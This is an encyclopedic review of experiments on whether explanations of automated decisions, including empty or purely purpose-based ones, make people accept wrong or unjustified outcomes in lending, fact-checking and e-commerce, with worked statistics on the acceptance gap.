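# Explanations that increase acceptance of wrong or unjustified automated decisions

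## What does it mean for an explanation to win acceptance it has not earned?

An automated decision system is software that scores or sorts people using data about them, then either decides the case or advises a person who does. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, schools to mark essays, and employers to shortlist applicants. Many systems also explain why they produced a given output. Lawmakers and engineers have wanted these explanations largely as a check on error, because someone who knows the reason for a decision should be better able to spot a bad one. But an explanation can also make people more willing to accept a decision, good or bad. Psychologists, marketing scholars and computer scientists have tested both effects in experiments, with mixed results.

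*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes Aisha, a mortgage applicant whom the bank's system turns down because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. Suppose the ratio on file is wrong, perhaps because a clerk mistyped a figure, the formula is faulty, or the records are out of date.

The bank could write that it refused Aisha's application because the application did not meet its requirements. This has the form of a reason, but Aisha learns nothing new from it. Researchers call this a placebic explanation, a term that goes back to a 1978 experiment at a photocopier. Or the bank could write that its system exists to keep customers from borrowing more than they can repay. This is a purpose, or teleological, explanation, which gives the system's goal but not how it decided. Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2020), in *Denied by an (Unexplainable)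 Algorithm*, found that people saw such explanations as fair even when the algorithm pursued its fair goal by an unfair mechanism.

Or the bank could send a feature-importance explanation, which lists the factors it used, with the debt-to-income ratio at the top and a bar showing how far each factor pushed the decision toward approval or denial. The bars can be computed with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A counterfactual explanation would instead state a change that would have led to a different decision, such as a debt-to-income ratio below some figure. Aisha could compare that figure with her own ratio and discover the mistake, but as Huang and Grote point out, nothing ensures that the bank will pick the one counterfactual that exposes it.

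### Right, faithful and convincing

Whether the refusal is right depends on Aisha's finances and on what the bank may lawfully and fairly consider. The explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the system's output, whether or not that output was right, and how convincing it is depends on the reader.

Computer scientists usually call the last property plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, points out that an explanation can have either property without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce fluent reasons that may not match what the model did. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with one that gives the correct grounds for an answer, since the system may have reached the same answer another way.

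The list of factors that Aisha gets is faithful. The ratio did lead to the refusal, and she may well find that convincing, since banks do refuse people who owe too much. The decision is still wrong, though. The list covers only the step from the recorded data to the refusal, and the mistake happened earlier. The American rule on credit refusals requires this kind of faithfulness. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, from the federal consumer finance regulator, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but lets the lender omit how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

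Faithful explanations can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined models that first highlight some words of a text and then classify the text from those words alone. The highlights are faithful by construction, but such a model could encode its verdict in their positions, which would mislead a reader who studies the words. On one set of film reviews, the pattern of highlighting alone, without the words, predicted a model's verdict 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Faithfulness is also hard to establish, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

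### How a decision can be wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) offers definitions that help sort the errors. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with characteristics *x* repays, and τ (tau) the bank's cut-off. A decision is normatively correct if it matches *y*. It is epistemically correct if the bank approves exactly when *p(x)* > τ, that is, if the true values of the characteristics the bank considers justify the decision. The bank does not know *p* and cannot be certain of *x*, so it decides using a model's estimate of the probability and a recorded version of the characteristics.

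Input data are false when the recorded characteristics differ from the true ones. Aisha's mistyped figure is one example, and Freiesleben and colleagues add that a lender may collect the court records of someone else with the same name. A misapplied rule is a different fault. The bank's limit on debt may be sensible and the data correct, but the software computes the ratio with the wrong formula.

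Mistaken predictions are harder to see, since every input may be true. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that rates Yaojun, a vegan, at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual that he would have scored lower if he ate meat is true of the model but irrelevant to his case. Even a perfect model would make some mistakes of this kind. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that refuses loans to a whole postcode because 80% of its residents pay late, and so refuses the 20% who pay on time. If the company knew only the postcode and required more than a 20% chance of timely payment, every refusal would be epistemically correct, but a fifth of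 them would be normatively wrong.

A decision can also rest on an unlawful or unfair criterion. Such a decision is unjustified even if the prediction behind it is correct. An applicant who would have defaulted still has a grievance if the bank refused her because of her race. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a job applicant whom the employer's model would have accepted if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. An employer that tells him only about the year of experience has given a true explanation of a discriminatory decision. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as "errors". This convention is workable, though as they say, it requires the researcher to choose a standard of fairness.

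### Decision subjects and advice users

Aisha is a decision subject, the person a decision is about. A loan officer, recruiter or doctor who sees the system's recommendation and then decides is an advice user. An experiment on one group is weak evidence about the other, because the two groups differ in what they want, know and can do.

The decision subject has a stake in the outcome. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* and found two in which people tended to rate an algorithm as fairer when its outcome favoured them. In another, the algorithm seemed more unfair the further the outcome was from the person's prediction. This mismatch, called an expectation violation, can affect a person's view of a system whether or not the system erred.

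The subject also knows at least her side of the facts. Aisha knows what she earns and owes, but she doesn't have the bank's record of it or the records of other applicants. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes an applicant who is told that she had too little credit history and too much debt. She fully understands this but can't check it. She has been told why she was refused, but she can't tell whether the decision was correct. She also can't reverse it, though she can object, appeal or go elsewhere. For her, acceptance therefore mostly means not objecting, but people also keep quiet because an appeal takes time or looks hopeless.

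The advice user can override the system and usually has a file to check it against, though how much this helps depends on what the file contains. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists accessible, observable and timely cues among the conditions for successful monitoring. A loan officer can recompute Aisha's ratio if she has the payslips, but not if she sees only a score and a list of factors. Officers and applicants are therefore likely to catch different errors. Aisha would easily spot an outdated salary that the officer might miss, while the officer, who sees many files, is far better placed to notice that nobody from a certain postcode ever gets a loan.

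### The acceptance gap

Acceptance means going along with a decision or recommendation, by following it or by not objecting. When an advice user follows AI advice that is wrong, researchers speak of overreliance; rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. An explanation that raises acceptance may be doing good or harm, depending on which decisions people newly accept. The acceptance gap captures this:

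acceptance gap = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

The gap is the share of right decisions that people accept minus the share of wrong decisions they accept. A useful explanation widens it. The gap is zero for someone who accepts every decision or accepts decisions at random.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 decisions are right and 20 are wrong. An explanation raises acceptance of the right ones from 70% to 80% and of the wrong ones from 60% to 75%. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 10 points to 5, even though the share of decisions that people correctly accept or reject rises from 64% to 69%.

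| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, of 80 | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong decisions accepted, of 20 | 12 | 15 |
| All decisions accepted, of 100 | 68 | 79 |
| Correct responses (right accepted, wrong rejected) | 64 | 69 |
| Acceptance gap | 10 points | 5 points |

People accept more decisions overall and respond correctly more often, but they also accept three more wrong decisions and are worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones. The number of correct responses rises only because most of the decisions were right. If half had been wrong, the same change in behaviour would have lowered it from 55 to 52.5 per hundred. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that the more often people follow a system, the closer their accuracy comes to the system's. If a system is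 right two-thirds of the time, people who follow it in two-thirds of cases could score anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which cases they pick.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from a system that combines several kinds of data, reports that explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from cases where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

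Langer and colleagues propose studying such behaviour with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, meaning how well people tell errors from sound outputs, from response bias, meaning how readily they report an error at all. The acceptance gap is only a rough measure of sensitivity, because it can also narrow when people simply become more accepting and both rates approach 100%. In the simplest version of the theory, a change in bias alone that raised acceptance of right decisions from 70% to 80% would raise acceptance of wrong ones from 60% to about 72%, narrowing the gap from 10 points to about 8. The explanation in the invented example narrows it to 5, so it has also made people worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

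*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction and applies it to an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan. Heatmap explanations and a plain statement of the model's accuracy led to similar losses from relying on the model too much or too little, but people who saw the accuracy figure were better at telling when to rely on it.

A person who agrees with the AI may have thought the same beforehand, in which case the advice changed nothing. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts, where it can, only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and computes acceptance separately for correct and incorrect advice. Measuring the two rates also requires knowing which decisions are wrong. Decision-makers ordinarily do not know this, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) observes, since otherwise they would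 not need an algorithm. For example, a bank seldom finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Later review can settle some cases, but the gap between the rates is far easier to measure in experiments, where the researcher knows the answers or plants the errors.

### Fairness ratings, trust and behaviour

Much research on decision subjects records how fair they find a system, but not whether they object. In *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021) argue that an effective explanation should raise perceived fairness "if and only if" the system is in fact fair. They argue that treating any rise in perceived fairness as a success assumes the system was fair to begin with.

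They proposed an experiment to test the criterion but had no results yet. Participants would read about a loan refused by an automated system. Half would read about a system built to approve men and women at equal rates, and the other half about one that decided mostly or wholly by gender. Each participant would get one of four kinds of explanation, except for a control group that would get none. If participants rated the two systems the same, or rated the unfair one higher, the explanation would have failed to let them see the fault. Participants would also have to share the definition of fairness in use, because a good rating from someone who accepts unequal approval rates would not show that the explanation had failed.

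Read strictly, the criterion requires more than a wider gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong decisions. Suppose an explanation raised acceptance of right decisions from 70% to 90% and of wrong ones from 60% to 70%. The gap would double from 10 to 20 percentage points, but people would still accept more wrong decisions than before. A study that reported only the difference between the two rates would not show this increase.

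Ratings are no substitute for observing what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A person may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway. Satisfaction differs from both, since a customer can be content with a courteous letter and still appeal. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), overreliance correlated at only 0.22 with a scale that included questions about trust in the AI, and at 0.10 with enjoyment of the task, while feeling competent had no correlation with how much people had learned. Even ratings that share a name may not be comparable. Starke and colleagues found no validated scale for the perceived fairness of algorithms, and seven of the studies they reviewed relied on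 a single question.

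## Does an explanation with no content raise trust?

A placebic explanation, which tells people nothing about the system, lets researchers separate the effect of getting a reason from the effect of learning something from it. If people become more willing to follow the system after reading one, the content can't be the cause. Most of these experiments treat participants as advice users. Because few include wrong advice, the experiments measure trust and overall acceptance but provide little evidence about the acceptance gap.

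### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, wanted to show that people often act without attending to what others say. (Ellen Langer is not the Langer who wrote on human oversight.) An experimenter in a New York university library waited until someone had put their papers on the copying machine and was about to pay, then asked to go first. Some people heard only "May I use the xerox machine?" Others heard the same request followed by "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. A third group heard "because I'm in a rush", which is a real but minor reason.

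The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more. The researchers reasoned that people who listened to the words would treat the empty reason like no reason, since it adds no information, while people acting from habit ("a favour plus a reason means yes") would treat it like the real one. They expected people to act from habit when the favour was small and to think when it was large.

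They approached 120 people, who agreed at these rates:

| Request | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Empty reason | 93% of 15 people | 24% of 25 people |
| Real reason | 94% of 16 people | 42% of 24 people |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large favours, it made no difference, as six of the 25 people given the empty reason agreed and so did six of the 25 given no reason. The real reason seemed to help with large favours, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

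These percentages come from small groups, and the rise from 60% to 93% reflects an increase from nine people to fourteen. For small favours, the researchers combined the two groups that heard a reason and found that they differed significantly from the group that heard none. Comparing only the empty reason with no reason gives a weaker result. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided, gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

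In a blog post, *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) puts the small-favour difference at just over two standard errors from zero, the usual borderline for statistical significance. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given an empty one and 62.5% when given a real one. The 12.5-point difference between no reason and an empty one has a standard error of about 11 points. The theory also predicts that an empty reason raises agreement more for small favours than for large ones. Gelman estimates this difference at 33 points with a standard error of 19, which is too noisy to rely on.

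The design had weaknesses. One of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses. The size of the favour also depended partly on how much the other person had to copy, so people asked for large favours more often had little to copy, and they may have differed in other ways.

A second experiment used letters, which is how many people learn that a bank has refused them. The researchers mailed a pointless five-question survey to 40 physicians and 40 people from the telephone directory. Some cover letters had a familiar form, either a signed request or an unsigned demand, and the others were signed demands or unsigned requests. Physicians returned 55% of the surveys that came with a familiar letter and 32% of the others. People from the directory returned 20% and 37%. The researchers had predicted no difference for the directory group. They suggested afterwards that office workers are used to different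 kinds of letters, which is possible.

Most people granted a small favour without hearing any reason, and 19 of 25 refused a large one after hearing the empty reason. Popular accounts usually leave out the results for large favours. Gelman quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote, contrary to these results, that people refused requests without a reason and accepted almost any statement that had the form of an explanation.

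Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the copier set-up with different wordings and concluded that people do listen. In a study of 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". Both are phrased as reasons, so people who responded only to form would have treated them alike. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, and reasons like "I don't want to wait" also did worse in them than the wordings from 1978.

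These were partial replications with altered conditions, and a sample of 42 people spread over several wordings could easily miss a real effect. Ellen Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which fits their own table but is a much weaker claim than the one the experiment is famous for. The two sets of findings may also be compatible. Unlike "I have to make copies", "I don't want to wait" has content that a listener can object to, namely that the speaker is putting their own convenience first.

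### A salad nobody asked for

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Participants were told to imagine they were choosing for their mother, who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms. She liked salad least of all foods and preferred to eat something else if this did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

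Ten people used the app without explanations. Ten got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten got real explanations, which mentioned calorie needs and body mass index and gave the system's certainty about each recommendation. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people in each of the other two groups did. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who got placebic explanations and all ten who got real ones.

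Eiband and colleagues only described these results, because the groups were so small, but the salad figures are easy to test. Suppose that the placebic text made no difference, and that four of the twenty people in the first two groups were going to choose salad in any case. The chance that all four would land in the placebic group is the number of ways to pick four people from that group divided by the number of ways to pick four from all twenty:

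C(10,4) / C(20,4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.043

All four could equally well have landed in the other group, so the two-sided *p* is about 0.09. The difference in stated trust is harder to attribute to chance (*p* is about 0.005 on the same test), although the trust question was one of several.

A bigger problem is that the placebic text was not empty. The app recommended salad to this group and said that its recommendation would bring the best result, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Only the reason is placebic. The promise of the best result was relevant, because the mother was willing to eat salad if she would lose much progress by avoiding it, and the group without explanations never saw that promise. All four people who chose salad after the placebic text said that they wanted the best possible result for her, and three of those who rejected it also mentioned the promised benefit.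 These participants may have been responding to the promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

Choosing the salad was also not clearly a mistake, because Eiband and colleagues deliberately left the case ambiguous. The experiment can therefore show that people followed a recommendation more often, but not that they followed a wrong one.

A Belgian experiment tested a clearer example of an explanation with no content. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert studied 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a website that recommends mathematics exercises. After each of five exercises, the site suggested three more. It told 12 pupils that it recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". It told another 12 how many attempts they would probably need and showed them a chart of how many their peers had needed. The other 13 got no explanation.

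The placebic sentence did not raise stated trust on any of the scales. Pupils who read it gave the site the lowest median ratings of the three groups for competence and integrity, though these differences could be due to chance. Several noticed that the sentence had no content. Yet this group accepted more recommendations than the pupils who got no explanation. The researchers report a one-sided *p* of 0.039, which is roughly 0.08 two-sided. One pupil wrote that since the site said the algorithm recommended the exercise, "thus I trust the algorithm". Two pupils in the group without explanations seemed to believe they had received one.

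The small-favour half of the copier experiment, the salad study and the mathematics-exercise study all suggest that an empty explanation has an effect, but each narrowly misses the usual significance threshold on a two-sided test. Three such results are better evidence than one, unless other researchers ran similar small studies, found nothing and never published them. The large-favour half of the copier experiment should be counted too, and it found a difference of exactly zero. Where the effect does appear, little is at stake for people who go along: a few minutes at a copier, an imaginary lunch or one more exercise.

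In *The Drawback of Insight* (Pias and colleagues, 2024), placebic explanations also made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did, according to a summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025).

Pupils on the mathematics site changed their behaviour without reporting more trust, and a much larger American study found something similar. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, asked 1,473 people how likely they were to share each of 20 news posts, half of them false. One group saw warning labels on the false posts. Another saw the same labels with a general explanation of how the labelling system worked, identical on every post. This explanation describes the system, so it is not placebic, but it gives no reason for any particular verdict. It did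 not raise stated trust in the labels, although weak evidence suggested that it made people better at sharing true posts and not false ones. The labels were always correct, so following them was never a mistake.

### Satisfied but no wiser

Shymanski and colleagues asked whether people can tell an empty explanation from a useful one when they are trying to learn. They taught 189 Americans, most of whom knew little about the subject, to choose when a person should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but fewer of them, and the best age depends on lifespan, marital status and the size of the pension.

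Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. A third of the participants, 63 people, saw nothing more. Another third also read a placebic explanation, for instance that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The remaining third read what the researchers call an actionable explanation, which gave a reusable rule: this person has a long lifespan, so they should file later to increase their monthly payments. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

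On the test, people who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after placebic explanations and 2.87 years after none. The actionable group clearly did better than the placebic one. It also earned significantly larger bonuses than the group without explanations, but the difference in error between those two groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). People who had read placebic explanations performed about as well as those who got none, within the limits the researchers had set for calling two results equivalent.

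Yet people who read placebic explanations were as satisfied with the AI agent that wrote them as people who read actionable ones, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers could not establish that the two groups were equally satisfied with the practice session or found the explanations equally helpful. They had also predicted that people would be more satisfied with a placebic explanation than with none. But the only rating that all three groups gave was for the practice session, and on that rating placebic explanations had no detectable advantage over no explanation.

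The experiment tests learning, not acceptance of errors, because the best ages participants saw were correct and they had no wrong advice to follow or reject. It does show that a satisfaction survey can fail to distinguish an explanation that teaches from one that doesn't. A bank that asked customers whether they liked its refusal letters might likewise not find out whether the letters taught them anything.

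*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested a different kind of empty explanation. Respondents judged how large a prediction system's error was, using the inputs, Shapley values and performance figures. Some also got an explanation written by a language model. Others got these explanations shuffled, so that each one described a different case. Unlike the placebic explanations in the copier study, the shuffled texts were full of specifics, but these had nothing to do with the case being judged.

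Neither kind of text improved accuracy, which was 45% with no text, 48% with the right text and 46% with a shuffled text that explained a different case. Both seemed to raise confidence, though the increase was clear for the right texts and borderline for the shuffled ones (*p* = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two.

### Human rules and machine rules

Some evidence suggests that an empty explanation works better when people believe that humans wrote the system's rules. In the study *In AI We Trust?* (Liu, 2021), 491 people used a website that they believed was an AI system for either detecting fake news or assessing personality. Half were told that humans had written the system's rules, and half that the system had learned its rules from data. Within each half, people got no explanation, a placebic (empty) one or a real one.

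Explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust overall, but in different ways in the two versions. Shymanski and colleagues report that placebic explanations, which have no content, had this effect only in the human version. Both versions were AI systems, so the comparison is between two origins of a rule, not between a person and a machine.

*Something's Fishy About It* (Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared human and AI moderators more directly, by studying how people react when a moderator removes online comments. According to Shymanski and colleagues' summary, a placebic reason made a human moderator seem less biased but had no such effect for an AI moderator. The study measured perceived bias rather than trust or acceptance. If the pattern holds, it limits how far the copier result applies to automated decisions, because the person at the copier was dealing with another person. A placebic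 letter signed by a loan officer might then soothe Aisha, the refused mortgage applicant, more than the same letter from a computer.

The two studies are hard to reconcile with the results for the salad and the mathematics exercises, where empty explanations from software apparently increased acceptance. Perhaps people follow a suggestion for reasons unrelated to how much they trust its source, as the pupils seem to have done.

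### Reasons that look wrong

A bad explanation may also lower people's opinion of a system if they notice that it is bad. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students pictures of cats and dogs with labels that supposedly came from a classifier. Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw red boxes around the parts of the picture that the classifier had supposedly used. In one version the boxes marked distinctive features such as ears, eyes and snouts, and in the other they marked patches of fur or background.

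The labels were correct either 95% or 70% of the time, and the students could easily see which ones were wrong. After 40 pictures, the researchers asked them to guess whether the system would get each of 50 new pictures right, and then to estimate its accuracy as a percentage. By both measures, students who had seen the meaningless boxes rated the system less accurate than students who had seen no boxes. The sensible boxes did not raise the estimates. At each accuracy level, students with and without boxes had seen the system get the same share of pictures right, so the meaningless boxes made students underrate its accuracy.

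Unlike "because I have to make copies", a box around a patch of grass has content. It implies that the classifier relied on the grass, which seems a foolish way to recognise a dog. Nourani and colleagues point out that the explanation might even have been faithful, because real classifiers sometimes rely on the background. Their students never had to follow or reject advice with anything at stake, so the experiment shows that perceived accuracy dropped, but not whether acceptance did.

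Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested whether people changed their answers in response to what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. For each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, eighty people read the lyrics, heard a clip and guessed whether the song had come first or last. They then saw an AI's predictions, which the researchers had arranged to be right exactly half the time, and could revise their guesses. Half of the participants also saw explanations from ChatGPT. To make these, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most.

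Seven of the 40 people given bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 given none. A difference that size would arise by chance more often than not, so it is weak evidence that the explanations made people more resistant. People rarely switched in either group, following the AI in about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, the rate was 9% without explanations and 7% with them. The group with explanations had also done better on the songs before seeing any AI prediction, so it may have had less reason to switch.

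However, people who saw the bogus explanations reported slightly higher trust in the AI, although only 31 of the 80 answered that questionnaire. Nobody remarked that some explanations referred to things the AI could not have known, such as the singer's delivery, when it supposedly had only the lyrics, title, country and artist. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that bogus explanations raise or lower acceptance. It does suggest that people are hard to persuade once they have committed to an answer.

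### Trust before any explanation

People may accept much of what a system tells them even when it gives no reasons, which makes it harder to measure what an explanation adds. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked twelve people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter appeared to measure how positive or negative their writing was. It actually moved at random with each word of more than four characters, with a slight drift in one direction.

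The median participant rated the meter 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people called it accurate as inaccurate. Several tested it by typing cheerful words and watching the needle, and this persuaded some of them. Others made excuses for it. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Another thought the meter was reacting to a bad mood that the writing did not show.

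These participants were the people being assessed, and they knew their own moods best. But the result had no consequences for them, and the study was a pilot without a comparison group, whose first four participants served to refine the design. The E-meter also came with some explanation. A line under the gauge falsely described the reading as the output of an algorithm that assesses how positive or negative the user's writing is, which is close to a purpose explanation.

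*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence, because it compared advice given alone with advice that came with good or bad reasons, and half of the advice was wrong. In the study, 300 Americans rated ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). They then saw the verdict of a supposed AI fact-checker and could change their ratings. One group saw only the verdict, which was that the statement was likely to be true or likely to be false. A second group also saw an implausible explanation, which was vague, irrelevant or in conflict with the verdict, such as a remark about cats when the statement was about humans. A third group saw the verdict with a plausible explanation, which ChatGPT had written to support the verdict even when the verdict was wrong.

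Averaged over the ten statements, 58% of people who saw only the verdict moved their rating towards it, compared with 60% of those who also saw a bad explanation and 69% of those who saw a plausible one. These figures include small shifts on a 21-point scale, which hardly count as acceptance. The share who changed sides, or who had no opinion and then formed one, was 24% with the verdict alone, 25% with a bad explanation and 35% with a plausible one.

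Bad reasons barely increased the influence of the verdict, but they did not reduce it either, even though 42% of the people who received them complained about the quality of the advice. Sergeeva and colleagues had no group that rated the statements twice without advice, so some of the change in ratings may have happened anyway. They also offered no reward for accuracy, and people with something to lose might have been more careful.

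The explanations mattered when the fact-checker was wrong, which happened on five statements. On three of them, most people in each group had the right answer before seeing any advice. In the group that saw only the verdict, the majority was still right about all three afterward. With bad explanations, the majority switched to the wrong answer on one of the three, and with plausible explanations, it switched on all three.

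## Do people refused by an algorithm object less when given a reason?

Most participants in the experiments on placebic explanations had little to lose by going along. A customer whose purchase has just been blocked has more at stake and can object by contacting the company. Tomaino and colleagues tested whether a purpose explanation makes such customers less likely to contact the company.

### One sentence added to a refusal

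The experiment took place on an e-commerce platform, where an algorithm judged whether buyers had enough money in their accounts. It made an exception for "elite users", whose past purchases suggested that they would soon top up. The experiment covered 16,399 declined purchases, averaging about US$164. The usual message stated only that the company had blocked the purchase "due to customer-related issues". For every seventh declined purchase, the researchers added the sentence "Company blocks such purchases to ensure the financial well-being of our customers."

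Tomaino and colleagues call the usual message placebic, so they compared a purpose explanation with a placebic one rather than with no explanation. Customers who got the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to complain to customer support.

*How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, the researchers' own account in INSEAD Knowledge, also says that every customer who got the usual message complained. Read literally, this means that about 14,000 blocked purchases all led to complaints, and 92.6% of the other customers complained too. This is hard to believe, since a customer with an empty account can top it up or give up on the purchase. Perhaps customers had to contact support to unblock a purchase, or perhaps the researchers set the complaint rate for the usual message to 100 and expressed the other rate relative to it.

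If they did, the true rate was still substantial. The researchers describe the drop as significant, and with about 2,340 purchases in one group and 14,060 in the other, a relative drop of 7.4% would be statistically significant only if at least about a quarter of customers complained after the usual message.

It isn't clear why the added sentence made a difference. "Customer-related issues" hints that the customer is at fault, while the added sentence presents the block as a kindness, so customers may have responded to the politer tone. The stated purpose of protecting customers from overspending also looks incomplete. The platform let some people buy without sufficient funds if it trusted them to pay soon, which suggests it was also protecting itself from unpaid bills.

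The researchers don't report how many of the refusals were wrong, or whether the missing complaints were the justified ones. So although the sentence raised acceptance, its effect on the acceptance gap is unknown.

Customers who got the sentence completed their purchases no less often than the others. This hints that the sentence didn't stop many people from complaining who could have had a wrong refusal reversed, since that should have lowered completions. But the drop might have been too small to notice. If one customer in twenty would have won a reversal by complaining, losing 7.4% of those reversals would lower the completion rate by about 0.4 percentage points, and in groups of this size chance alone can move the rate by a full point. Customers could presumably also complete a purchase by topping up, whether or not the refusal was right.

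Support staff also closed this group's complaints nearly two hours sooner on average, which the researchers interpret as a sign that customers were calmer. The average would also fall if the sentence had discouraged people with long disputes from complaining, and those people might have had the best grounds for complaint. To explain the whole difference, the missing complaints would have had to take about 25 hours longer than average to close. That is possible, because the researchers measured elapsed time rather than hours of work, but there is no direct evidence for it.

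### Fair reasons, unfair reasons and no reason

Tomaino and colleagues followed the field experiment with three online ones. In the first, people took a visual perception test and immediately got a result, apparently from an algorithm. Some were told where they had gone wrong, while others got a general purpose explanation or none. When people could retake the test, those who had been told where they went wrong were more likely to do so and were more satisfied than the rest. When people could not retake it, they found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying and preferred either to none.

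In a later version of their working paper, Tomaino and colleagues say that purpose explanations leave out information that might help customers reverse a refusal or prevent the next one. The perception test suggests that people notice this information is missing when they can see a use for it. A customer who doesn't suspect a mistake, or doesn't know that an appeal could succeed, may not notice the omission.

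The second online experiment tested an openly unfair reason. At the end of the perception test, participants unexpectedly had to answer extra questions. Some got no explanation, some read that the questions served the researchers' scientific aims, and others read that the researchers had singled out certain participants to get more work from them without paying more. Participants were most satisfied when given the scientific reason, less satisfied with the unfair one, and least satisfied with no reason.

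In the third, everyone learned the purpose of the extra questions. One group was told nothing more, one also read a plain account of how an algorithm had picked them, and one read that the choice came from "a complicated black-box algorithm which cannot be explained". The black-box group gave the lowest ratings for both satisfaction and fairness. The other two groups gave equal ratings on both. A company that can't explain its system would therefore get better ratings by not saying so.

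These three experiments measured satisfaction and perceived fairness, not objections. Being asked a few extra questions is also a much smaller wrong than being refused a mortgage. The researchers concede that their findings might give less forthcoming companies "a transparency workaround". They suggest that regulators teach consumers that an algorithm with a fair goal may pursue it by unfair means, but none of their experiments tests this remedy.

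Explanations with more content can also improve attitudes. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, studied how explanations affect "informational fairness", or how adequate people find the information they get about an automated decision. People thought better of a system the more they learned about it. In an experiment on grading, however, the fullest disclosure lowered trust.

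### A refusal that penalised women

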